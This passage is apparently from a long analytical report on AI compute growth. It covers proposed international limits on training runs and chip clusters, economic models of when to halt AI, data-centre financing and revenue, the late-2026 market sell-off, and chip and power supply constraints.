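Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other country. The two countries would each have a veto over the technical body that runs the system. The main limits are on training runs, measured in operations (FLOP), and on chip clusters, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
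| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Other training runs above 10²² operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training runs below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Moving clusters to those facilities and registering them | Within 120 days |
| Updating the register | At least every 90 days |
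| Notice before moving chips | At least 14 days |

The training and cluster limits work together because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow for a large illegal run. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week at full speed to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A one-gigawatt site with 714,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 24 minutes.

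The cluster limit is also stricter than the American export rule of November 2026, whose threshold of about 750 H100s is 47 times as high.

Before a run that needs approval can begin, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and agree in writing. The developer has to submit its code and data and may use only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations.

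The register must list the location, type and number of the chips in each large cluster, how they connect to each other and, where possible, their serial numbers. Owners keep their existing chips and can keep running existing AI models under monitoring. Smaller sets of chips can stay where they are, as long as nobody links them into a larger cluster. Broken chips count as working until the coalition certifies their destruction.

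These limits would stop most progress at the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the leading models in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. The limits would not cap total compute, because companies could still add chips in monitored facilities to run existing models. But the training ban would remove one of the main reasons to build gigawatt sites, and investors who were paying for the chance to automate most human work would have to settle for income from existing AI. Construction would probably slow sharply, but guaranteeing a freeze would require a separate limit on new chips.

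Amodei's proposals would affect construction much less. A company that waits longer between models can keep adding chips to serve its customers, and may want more for safety research.

### When a society would choose to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk a society should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and a planner decides how many years to use it.

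Another year of AI is worth having as long as the gain in consumption outweighs the added risk to life. If *g* is the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, society should stop when

*v* = *g*/*δ*

Jones takes *v* to be about 6 today, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. With his growth and risk figures, *g*/*δ* is 10, and AI is worth using at first. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises until it reaches 10.

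How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when *γ* is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3.

| *γ* | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
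| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

In the first row, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the second row, society stops within five years. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* would be 5, which is below today's *v* of 6, so society would never begin, whatever the value of *γ*.

Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does, so a society might accept much more risk for them. The simple model leaves out the possibility that research could make AI safer during a pause. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option to pause, and after a correction in 2025 its results favoured pausing in some cases.

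Jones's planner chooses for everyone, which no company can do. A company that stopped where the planner would stop would give up all its profits from further progress, but most of the risk would remain because its rivals would continue. So even if every company accepted Jones's figures, they could all go past the point where they would jointly prefer to stop.

### Lost benefits, cheating and stored-up hardware

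If AI could soon cure major diseases, a halt would lead to more deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. MIRI's draft would allow exceptions for medical AI, self-driving cars and other uses that the coalition considered safe, but MIRI accepts that the world would still lose some benefits.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could immediately halve that number, a ten-year halt would lead to roughly 300 million deaths that AI could have prevented. That is just under 4 per cent of everyone alive, so the halt would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 4 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt. But anyone who thinks the total risk is below 4 per cent, or that a halt would hardly reduce it, has good reason to oppose one.

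Critics also say that a halt would reward whoever broke it. Scher and colleagues agree that the United States should not expect much from stopping alone, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose combining monitoring with export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. Letting owners keep their chips makes enforcement harder, because a government that left the agreement could start a large training run quickly. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to let owners keep their chips partly to make the agreement politically acceptable, which makes it more dependent on inspections.

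Another objection is that AI might improve suddenly when a halt ended. Suppose governments restricted training for five years while companies doubled the stock of compute each year to serve customers. Developers could then use 32 times as much compute as before the halt. If research continued and training efficiency also tripled each year, they could get the equivalent of 7,776 times as much. Critics of a halt would prefer developers to use new hardware as it arrives, so that society can adapt to each improvement.

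On the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that racing ahead doesn't prevent sudden jumps in AI capability (*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*). Once developers have trained a model on a huge number of chips, they can use those chips to run many copies of it. An AI system that needed much of the world's compute might also find ways to run on far less. They add that meeting smarter systems sooner doesn't teach anyone how to control them.

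That is a good reply to the argument for racing, but a halt could still make a later jump bigger. The size of the jump depends on what the agreement restricts. A ban on research would remove most of the 7,776-fold increase, and a freeze on new chips would remove the rest. An agreement that capped training but let the build-out continue would risk the largest jump, unless governments raised the cap in small steps.

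### Why the limits would have to be global and lasting

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that regulation could prevent explosive growth only if restraint were global and lasting. If one country with 1 per cent of world output rejected the limits and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, its output would exceed the rest of the world's after about 20 years. Long before then, other governments would face pressure to drop the limits too.

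Military risk makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so their draft agreement also restricts chip supplies to countries outside the coalition.

A limit on training would be hard to maintain because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. After ten years, 16 H100s could train it in about 18 minutes. Governments would have to lower the thresholds repeatedly or slow research on training methods, and eventually they might have to monitor ordinary computers.

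The institute's ban on research is a response to this problem, but it may be the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a researcher with a new idea is easier to hide than a large data centre. The institute hopes enforcement would be manageable because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills.

### Technologies that people have turned down

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks people are too quick to assume that nobody can stop a profitable technology. Her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists cases of societies holding back, including on nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and some medical research. Human genetic modification may be her best example. It could make a country more competitive, yet governments have mostly refrained from pursuing it, without needing a treaty to restrain each other.

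Her examples also count against the idea that only an international agreement could work. Most of the restraint came from national regulators, public disapproval and professional rules, often in several countries at once. If people came to see advanced AI as they see human cloning, many governments might restrict it for their own reasons, and an agreement would only have to cover the few that didn't.

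Carl Shulman answers, as he does about nuclear power, that AI offers a much larger reward in income and military strength. The reward would also come sooner. Genetic modification would take a generation to produce more capable workers, but a chip that did a skilled person's job could pay for itself in weeks. Few governments have refused a technology that offered so much so soon, so Grace's cases are weak evidence of how they would behave if Shulman is right about what AI can do.

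If Acemoglu is closer to the truth, AI is more like the technologies on her list. Governments could then restrict it at a modest cost, and a few determined countries might be enough to hold it back. But if the gains were that small, investors would probably stop paying for the build-out before governments agreed to limit it.

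## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

Investors will keep paying for data centres only while they expect their money back. A site therefore has to earn enough to repay its cost, with interest, before its chips wear out or fall too far behind newer ones.

### What one gigawatt must earn

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), who teaches finance at Columbia Business School, estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI site in the United States costs about $41 billion. This total is five times his estimate for a typical 200-megawatt site. It consists of $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $11 billion for the building and $2 billion for power infrastructure.

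An owner who borrows the purchase price *P* at interest rate *r* and repays it in equal instalments over *n* years, as with a mortgage, pays each year

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

At 6 per cent, the $28 billion of equipment costs $6.65 billion a year if it lasts five years. The building and power infrastructure add $1.13 billion a year over 20 years, and electricity adds $0.53 billion a year at the price used earlier. The gigawatt therefore has to bring in about $8.3 billion a year to cover these costs, before staff, repairs and tax.

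| Interest rate and chip life | Computing equipment | Building and power infrastructure | Electricity | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, five years | $6.65 billion | $1.13 billion | $0.53 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 11%, five years | $7.58 billion | $1.63 billion | $0.53 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 6%, three years | $10.48 billion | $1.13 billion | $0.53 billion | $12.1 billion |
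| 11%, three years | $11.46 billion | $1.63 billion | $0.53 billion | $13.6 billion |

Raising the interest rate from 6 to 11 per cent increases the yearly charge on five-year chips by about 14 per cent. Keeping the rate at 6 per cent but cutting the chips' life to three years increases it by about 58 per cent, because the owner has to recover the price over three years instead of five. How long chips stay useful therefore matters more to investors than a few points of interest.

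Nobody knows how long AI chips will keep earning money. Alphabet assumes in its accounts that servers last six years, but according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*, faster chips displace old ones every two or three years, and the value of a used chip is unknown. Both figures could be right, since an old chip can be rented out for less demanding work at a lower price.

Chip rents would help to settle this. Van Nieuwerburgh's design has room for about 421,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips per gigawatt. To bring in $8.3 billion a year, each chip has to earn $2.25 an hour if it is rented all the time, or $2.81 if it is rented 80 per cent of the time. If chips last only three years, each has to earn $3.29 an hour even when rented all the time. Electricity costs only about 14 cents an hour, so an owner would keep running a chip that rented for $1, but nobody would buy another at the same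 purchase price. Rents on new chips are therefore a better guide to future construction than the number of chips in use.

As a rule of thumb, each dollar spent on a site has to bring in about 20 cents a year, or 30 cents if the chips last only three years.

### Revenue from cloud customers

The companies that rent out compute are growing fast enough to make repayment plausible. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives these figures for the third quarter of 2026:

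| Cloud business | Revenue | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |

Together the three cloud businesses took in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at a yearly rate. Because data centres take time to open, it makes sense to compare this increase with what companies spent in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $416 billion that year, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). If each dollar spent must bring in 20 cents a year, they need about $84 billion a year to repay it, and the increase at the three cloud businesses alone is nearly twice that.

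The comparison makes them look better off than they are, because a cloud company also pays for engineers, software and sales. If half of each new dollar of revenue went on such costs, about $79 billion would be left, which is slightly too little. Some of the growth also came from cloud services unrelated to AI, and Google's figure includes sales of its own chips to other data-centre owners, which bring in money once instead of every year. On the other hand, the $416 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and Meta's spending, which Meta recovers mainly through advertising.

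Repaying the spending gets harder in 2027, because the same five companies expect to spend $801 billion in 2026. They would need another $162 billion a year to repay that, or $237 billion if the chips last three years. Amazon's Andy Jassy projects that AWS will grow more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40 per cent from its current run rate of $184 billion would add about $74 billion in the first year. Amazon would need about $45 billion a year to repay the $220 billion it plans to spend in 2026. If Jassy is right, Amazon can probably repay its lenders and still make money.

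### What the AI developers earn

Much of the cloud companies' new revenue comes from AI developers, so the developers' own sales matter. Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue run rate was near $70 billion at the end of September. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gives Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of about $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That figure now looks low, because it would leave only about $30 billion for Anthropic.

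A growing company's run rate is also larger than the revenue it has collected over the past year. If sales grow at a constant percentage rate and double over a year, the run rate at the end is about 39 per cent higher than the year's revenue.

Adding AI developers' sales to cloud companies' sales counts some money twice. If a customer pays OpenAI $20 and OpenAI pays Microsoft $12 of it, the two companies report $32 in revenue, but the customer has paid only $20. Developers also pay for some of their compute with investors' money, so cloud revenue can grow for a while even if users pay too little to support it. A developer that could no longer raise money would have to cut its orders, and cloud companies would lose revenue that had looked secure.

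In May 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) said that most organisations were using AI for small efficiency gains, which made it hard for their technology chiefs to prove its value. This is an analyst's judgement without survey figures to support it. Cloud revenue grew faster afterwards, so the difficulty had not yet stopped customers from buying more. But customers who can't prove AI's value have a reason to cut it first if their own sales fall.

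### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

In October, Gartner forecast that data-centre owners would earn far too little by 2030 to cover their costs and give investors a 12 per cent return. According to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), Gartner put announced capital spending, financing costs and that return at $8.5 trillion in total. It expects at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue to reach the data centres, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

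Gartner's description suggests that this method requires owners to recover the whole cost by the end of 2030. If so, it overstates the problem, because a chip installed in 2030 would still have most of its life ahead of it. Gartner expects companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2026 and $6 trillion over the following four years. Suppose spending rises in even steps to $1.8 trillion in 2030 and everything lasts five years. At the end of 2030, the unused life of the owners' equipment would account for $3.9 trillion of what they paid. Subtracting that from the $8.5 trillion leaves $4.6 trillion to recover by then, about $1 trillion more than Gartner's revenue forecast.

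A trillion dollars is still a large loss, and the $8.5 trillion apparently leaves out electricity and staff. Gartner does not expect owners to reach a 12 per cent return before the end of 2032. It also warns that by 2030 they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets, recording them in their accounts as worth less than they paid.

Its revenue forecast could also be too cautious. Gartner expects customers to spend $66 billion on renting AI-optimised infrastructure in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030. But Synergy Research Group, as reported by TelecomTV, says AI-specific services already make up about a third of a cloud market worth $167.7 billion a quarter. That is about $220 billion a year, more than three times Gartner's figure for 2027. Synergy's category is broader, because it includes software platforms as well as rented machines, but the difference is large enough to make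 Gartner's forecast look doubtful.

Gartner has a stronger case when it predicts that more than 80 per cent of neoclouds will lose their independence by 2030. A hyperscaler can cover a few bad years with income from advertising, shopping or office software, while a neocloud has to pay for its chips solely by renting them out. Larger companies would probably take over many of the neoclouds' sites.

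### Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates what it would cost to build everything that developers plan in the United States. He expects them to complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW later. At $41 billion per GW, the first group would cost about $7.5 trillion. Early work on the later projects would bring the total for 2025–2032 to $10.3 trillion, or 3.6 per cent of American output a year, compared with 2.2 per cent a year for railways in the late nineteenth century.

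His draft paper in March gave a total of $8.2 trillion for 200 GW. The cost per gigawatt has not changed since, so the increase comes from a longer list of projects. Developers often announce sites that they never build, and he acknowledges that shortages of power or chips could hold back many of the listed projects.

He calculates that the AI industry would need revenue of about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn the return investors expect. Starting from $100 billion, revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 per cent a year. Even starting from $150 billion, it would have to grow by about 70 per cent a year.

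The $3.7 trillion works out at $20 billion for each of the 183 GW, well above the $8.3 billion per gigawatt a year that repays a site at 6 per cent. Repaying all 183 GW at that return would take about $1.5 trillion a year. But investors want more than 6 per cent, and AI companies must also cover salaries and research and make a profit. Lenders could therefore get their money back while shareholders are badly disappointed.

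Both totals far exceed what AI earns now, but the money has not been spent yet. Investors can check revenue each year and stop funding new sites if it falls behind. If they did, total spending would be less than $10.3 trillion, and the stronger version of the claim would probably be false.

### Why cash is running short

The European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow had turned negative at most hyperscalers in 2026, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish news report. The Irish Times puts the combined shortfall of five hyperscalers at $93 billion for the year. They had a combined surplus of $187 billion in 2025.

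These companies differ widely in how far their operating cash flow covers their capital spending. Oracle's planned spending is 138 per cent above its cash flow, and Amazon's is 36 per cent above. Meta's spending roughly equals its cash flow. Alphabet and Microsoft were on course to spend slightly less than theirs over the full year, although Alphabet spent more than its cash flow in the second and third quarters.

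A company's free cash flow can be negative even when every data centre it builds is a sound investment, because fast growth needs money from elsewhere. Suppose each site earns exactly enough, after running costs, to repay its computing equipment over five years and its building and power infrastructure over 20, with 6 per cent interest. If the company increases its spending by 70 per cent a year, as the four largest have done recently, the sites it built in the previous five years would supply about a quarter of the cash it needs for this year's construction. If it kept spending flat for five years, they would supply about 95 per cent.

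So far, lenders have provided the money. In the first nine months of 2026, the five hyperscalers sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, according to the Italian news site LaC News24 (2026). Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' capital spending to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.

The ECB estimates that in mid-2026 the technology giants had, besides their bonds, more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets, much more than the debts they report. It also warns that many of the loans will outlast the chips they paid for. A company with a ten-year loan and five-year chips has to buy a second set while still paying for the first.

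### The Hyperion deal

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a company can build on this scale without reporting most of the debt. Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80 per cent to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 the joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the total investment at about $30 billion, so lenders supplied around 90 per cent.

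The site will have about 2 GW of capacity, so the $30 billion comes to $15 billion per gigawatt. That is close to his benchmark of $13 billion for a building and its power infrastructure, so the total apparently doesn't include the chips. At his prices, filling the site with chips would cost another $56 billion.

Meta is the only tenant. It has arranged five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, but can leave all or part of the site whenever a lease comes up for renewal. Beignet would then sell whatever Meta vacated. If the sale brought in less than an agreed minimum, Meta would pay the difference. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the sale brought in $8 billion, Meta would owe $12 billion.

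Under this guarantee, Meta can leave the building but still has an obligation to the lenders. Their repayment therefore depends mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and only indirectly on the success of AI. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta itself, but lenders still demanded a yield of 6.58 per cent, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on ordinary bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta doesn't yet have to record the future leases or the guarantee as debts, so it appears to shareholders to owe less.

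The project will have little spare cash to cover what it owes. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that Beignet will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 it owes. An 11 per cent fall in that cash would leave it with less than it owes. Meta's rent is fixed by contract while a lease lasts, so the main risks are a delayed opening, higher costs or Meta leaving when a lease ends.

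Trouble at one customer can also weaken several deals at once. A second venture, Sopaipilla, borrowed about $12.5 billion for Meta's site in El Paso, where funds run by BlackRock own 80 per cent. Schmedders notes that S&P gave both projects' bonds a negative outlook at the same time as it gave Meta one. Meta, Beignet and Sopaipilla all depended on the same company, so holding bonds from all three spread an investor's risk less than it might have seemed to.

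### Suppliers that pay their customers

A chipmaker can keep its sales growing by helping customers pay. Suppose it buys $10 billion of new shares in a neocloud, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales but ends up with less cash than before, because it still has to pay to make the chips. It has in effect exchanged the chips for shares, which are a good investment if the neocloud does well and worthless if it fails.

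Nvidia has invested in its customers, backed loans for their data centres and promised to buy any compute that CoreWeave can't sell through 2032. The promise makes CoreWeave a safer borrower because its lenders know that somebody will pay for the compute. But if demand fell, Nvidia would have to pay for the unsold compute as its own sales were falling.

CoreWeave would otherwise be a risky borrower. Schmedders notes that Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it. CoreWeave has to renew contracts or find new customers to make the loan payments in those last two years.

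Supplier finance makes sales figures weaker evidence that outside investors and customers support the build-out, but it doesn't prove that demand isn't real. Carmakers also lend to their customers, most of whom want a car. Croucher reports that Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about such financing. If it provided less, neoclouds would have to persuade ordinary lenders to fund them, and the build-out's growth would depend more on what AI earns.

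### The sell-off of autumn 2026

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* used Anthropic's expansion to argue that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first limit on compute. Events in the following months gave reasons to doubt that view.

Borrowing had already become more expensive. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2026 for the first time since 2023, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds was near 5 per cent by November. On 14 October, the day Gartner published its forecast, CoreWeave's shares fell by as much as 17 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble After Gartner Forecasts 80% Of Neocloud Market*. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular assets, fell to prices that suggested investors feared a default. Chief executive Mike Intrator called the market irrational and said that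 signed orders more than covered the company's debts.

Some large lenders also pulled back. By late October the bond manager Pimco had sold about half of the $18 billion of Hyperion debt it bought in 2025, and about half of a $10 billion investment in an Oracle data centre. It sold at a profit, so it was partly taking gains.

In the week ending 20 November, the Nasdaq share index fell 10 per cent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Nvidia had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled, so weak chip sales can't explain the fall.

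Several of the causes had little to do with AI's earnings:

- Rising interest rates make distant profits worth less in every industry. At 4 per cent, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $68 today, and at 6 per cent it is worth $56.
- Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a personal scandal. Nvidia's shares fell 23 per cent that week and rose sharply when the board reinstated him on the following Monday.
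- Democrats made gains in the midterm elections, which raised the chance of rules that would slow data-centre construction. This concerns the build-out, but it says nothing about demand for AI.

Interest rates are partly tied to the build-out, because Fed officials have considered whether so much construction adds to inflation. Anthropic's record share sale in the same week also tested how much investors would pay for AI companies. Nobody can say how much of the 10 per cent each cause explains.

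Share prices recovered part of the loss within days. Investing News Network reports that at the end of November the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025, although CoreWeave's credit risk was still reaching new highs late in the month.

The bond market gives a clearer picture because it separates borrowers by how much they depend on AI. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds due between 2029 and 2033. The table shows how much credit spreads (the extra yield above a safe benchmark) typically widened in the three months to early December.

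| Borrower | Median widening, basis points |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 178 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |

Spreads are better evidence than share prices of how lenders see AI, because they leave out the general rise in interest rates. Lenders had become much more worried about projects that depend on future rent and about Oracle, whose debts are very large for the cash it generates, but their view of the other four had barely changed.

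A good project could absorb even the wider spread. Adding 118 basis points to the 6 per cent rate used earlier raises the yearly revenue that a gigawatt needs by about 4 per cent, from $8.3 billion to $8.6 billion. The danger is that lenders refuse to lend at any reasonable price, and CoreWeave came closest to this. It said in November that it wouldn't sell ordinary bonds at current prices and would borrow against customer contracts instead. At the end of the month its banks began selling a loan backed by its contract with Meta. Lenders were apparently still willing to rely on Meta's payments after they had stopped trusting CoreWeave's own credit.

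The four largest companies set their spending plans in late October, before the worst of the selling. Amazon kept its plan, Meta raised the lower end of its range, and three of the four expected to spend more in 2027. Their next results will show whether they changed those plans after the November selling. Some analysts already expected a slowdown. Ohsung Kwon of the bank Wells Fargo says in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027* that most investors think AI spending will slow meaningfully in 2028. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, expects growth to moderate in 2027, but thinks higher borrowing costs are unlikely to derail the build-out as long as financing is available.

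### How to recognise a retreat

Share prices fell and recovered several times in 2026 while construction continued, so they will be a poor guide to whether investors are ending the build-out. Bazilian (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, suggests watching how fully customers use the data centres, how much cash the centres generate, whether lenders keep buying the debt, and how many sites actually get power. The table adds rough thresholds.

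| Figure | Autumn 2026 | What would suggest that investors are ending the build-out |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four largest companies | Growing, with three expecting more in 2027 | A cut of more than about a quarter in a year |
| Credit spreads of the four largest companies | Up 15 basis points in three months | A rise as large as the one for data-centre projects, or failed bond sales |
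| Cloud market growth | 55% a year | A sharp fall while chips stand idle |
| Hourly rent of a new GB300 chip | Break-even at about $2.25 | Rents that stay below break-even |
| Lease renewals and customer contracts | Hyperion's first lease begins in 2029 | Large tenants leaving or cancelling |

As calculated earlier, companies would add less compute than the year before if capital spending fell by more than about 26 per cent.

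The table omits free cash flow because it would improve if companies stopped building, which readers could mistake for AI starting to pay for itself. A fall in spending can also be misread, since its likely cause depends on chip rents. If rents are rising, companies probably can't get enough chips or power, but if rents are falling too, customers or investors have probably lost interest.

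## Whether chips, power and local consent can keep up

Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter of 2026 because companies that rent AI chips to it delivered late, according to udn. Part of the missing capacity will now arrive in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's spending total includes finance leases, which companies record much like equipment purchases, so late deliveries lower the total.

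This is Microsoft's own explanation, but its fast-growing cloud revenue and its plan to spend more next quarter support it. The shortfall was only a tenth of one company's quarterly spending. Larger shortages of chips, power or permission to build could stop the build-out from growing while customers were still waiting.

### Why AI chips are scarce

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. A step called advanced packaging joins the two. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* found that processors were the easiest part to make more of, because Nvidia's H100 used only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. Nvidia could get more of that capacity by outbidding phone makers.

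Packaging and memory had no such reserve. TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60 per cent a year until 2026. New packaging plants need specially trained staff and machines from many suppliers. Memory makers got much of their extra HBM by converting production lines that had made ordinary memory, which left less ordinary memory for other buyers.

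Both shortages have lasted. In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that HBM had become scarce over the previous six months and would stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. In November the agency said shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment would continue in the coming years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

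Yet output has grown very fast during the shortage. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and because the newer chips were more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. Buyers wanted even more, so prices rose and some orders had to wait, but this kind of shortage only slows growth.

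### How long power takes

Most of the equipment inside a data centre arrives within a year or two of being ordered, but the power lines outside can take far longer. The table gives typical American times. Its figures for power come from Epoch AI's 2024 study, and those for computing sites from Epoch's later work on lead times.

| Input | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Large cluster of AI chips | 1–2 years |
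| Site of more than 1 GW | 1–3 years |
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| New transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Power station of more than 3 GW | About 5 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years |
| Long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |

Build times vary widely between projects. Elon Musk's AI company xAI completed its Colossus cluster, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, while Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four or five years. The time given for a gas plant holds only if the builder can get a turbine. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and manufacturers have struggled to keep up.

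More than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large electricity users are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). The IEA estimates that yearly grid investment, now $400 billion, must rise by about half to meet the demand it expects by 2030.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the limits to 2030

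In 2024 the computing used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI asked whether that growth could continue until 2030. If it did, the largest run would then use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. For each of four inputs that might limit growth, Epoch AI estimated how much one company could obtain by 2030 and calculated the largest run that amount would allow.

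For power, they began with Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, somewhat more than Aschenbrenner's 1,400, the run needed 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computing, but they expected chips to be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

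They then estimated the power supply. American data centres of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity, which might reach 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80 per cent of its share for one run, it could draw about 8 GW across several linked sites, slightly more than the run needed.

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
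|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Tokens are the fragments of words, images or sound that a model learns from. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion of them, and the indexed web held perhaps 500 trillion. Latency limits training because each learning step has to finish before the next can begin. Adding chips lets a developer process more data in each step, but beyond some point the extra data stops helping. The data and latency limits lay mostly above the target, so Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

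Later estimates of the power one project would need are similar. Epoch AI calculated in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI reports that later work with the American power industry's research institute gave an estimate of 4–16 GW for the largest training runs.

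The supply of power now looks larger than the 2024 study assumed. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* put American AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025 and assumed that this was half the world's total. By September 2026 the IEA was tracking 93 large AI sites worldwide with 17 GW, ten times as much as two years earlier. They will have about 50 GW when finished. If half of that is American, these sites alone will account for 25 of the 30 GW that the 2024 study expected by 2030. Epoch AI was cautious and assumed no more power than utilities and outside analysts were already forecasting.

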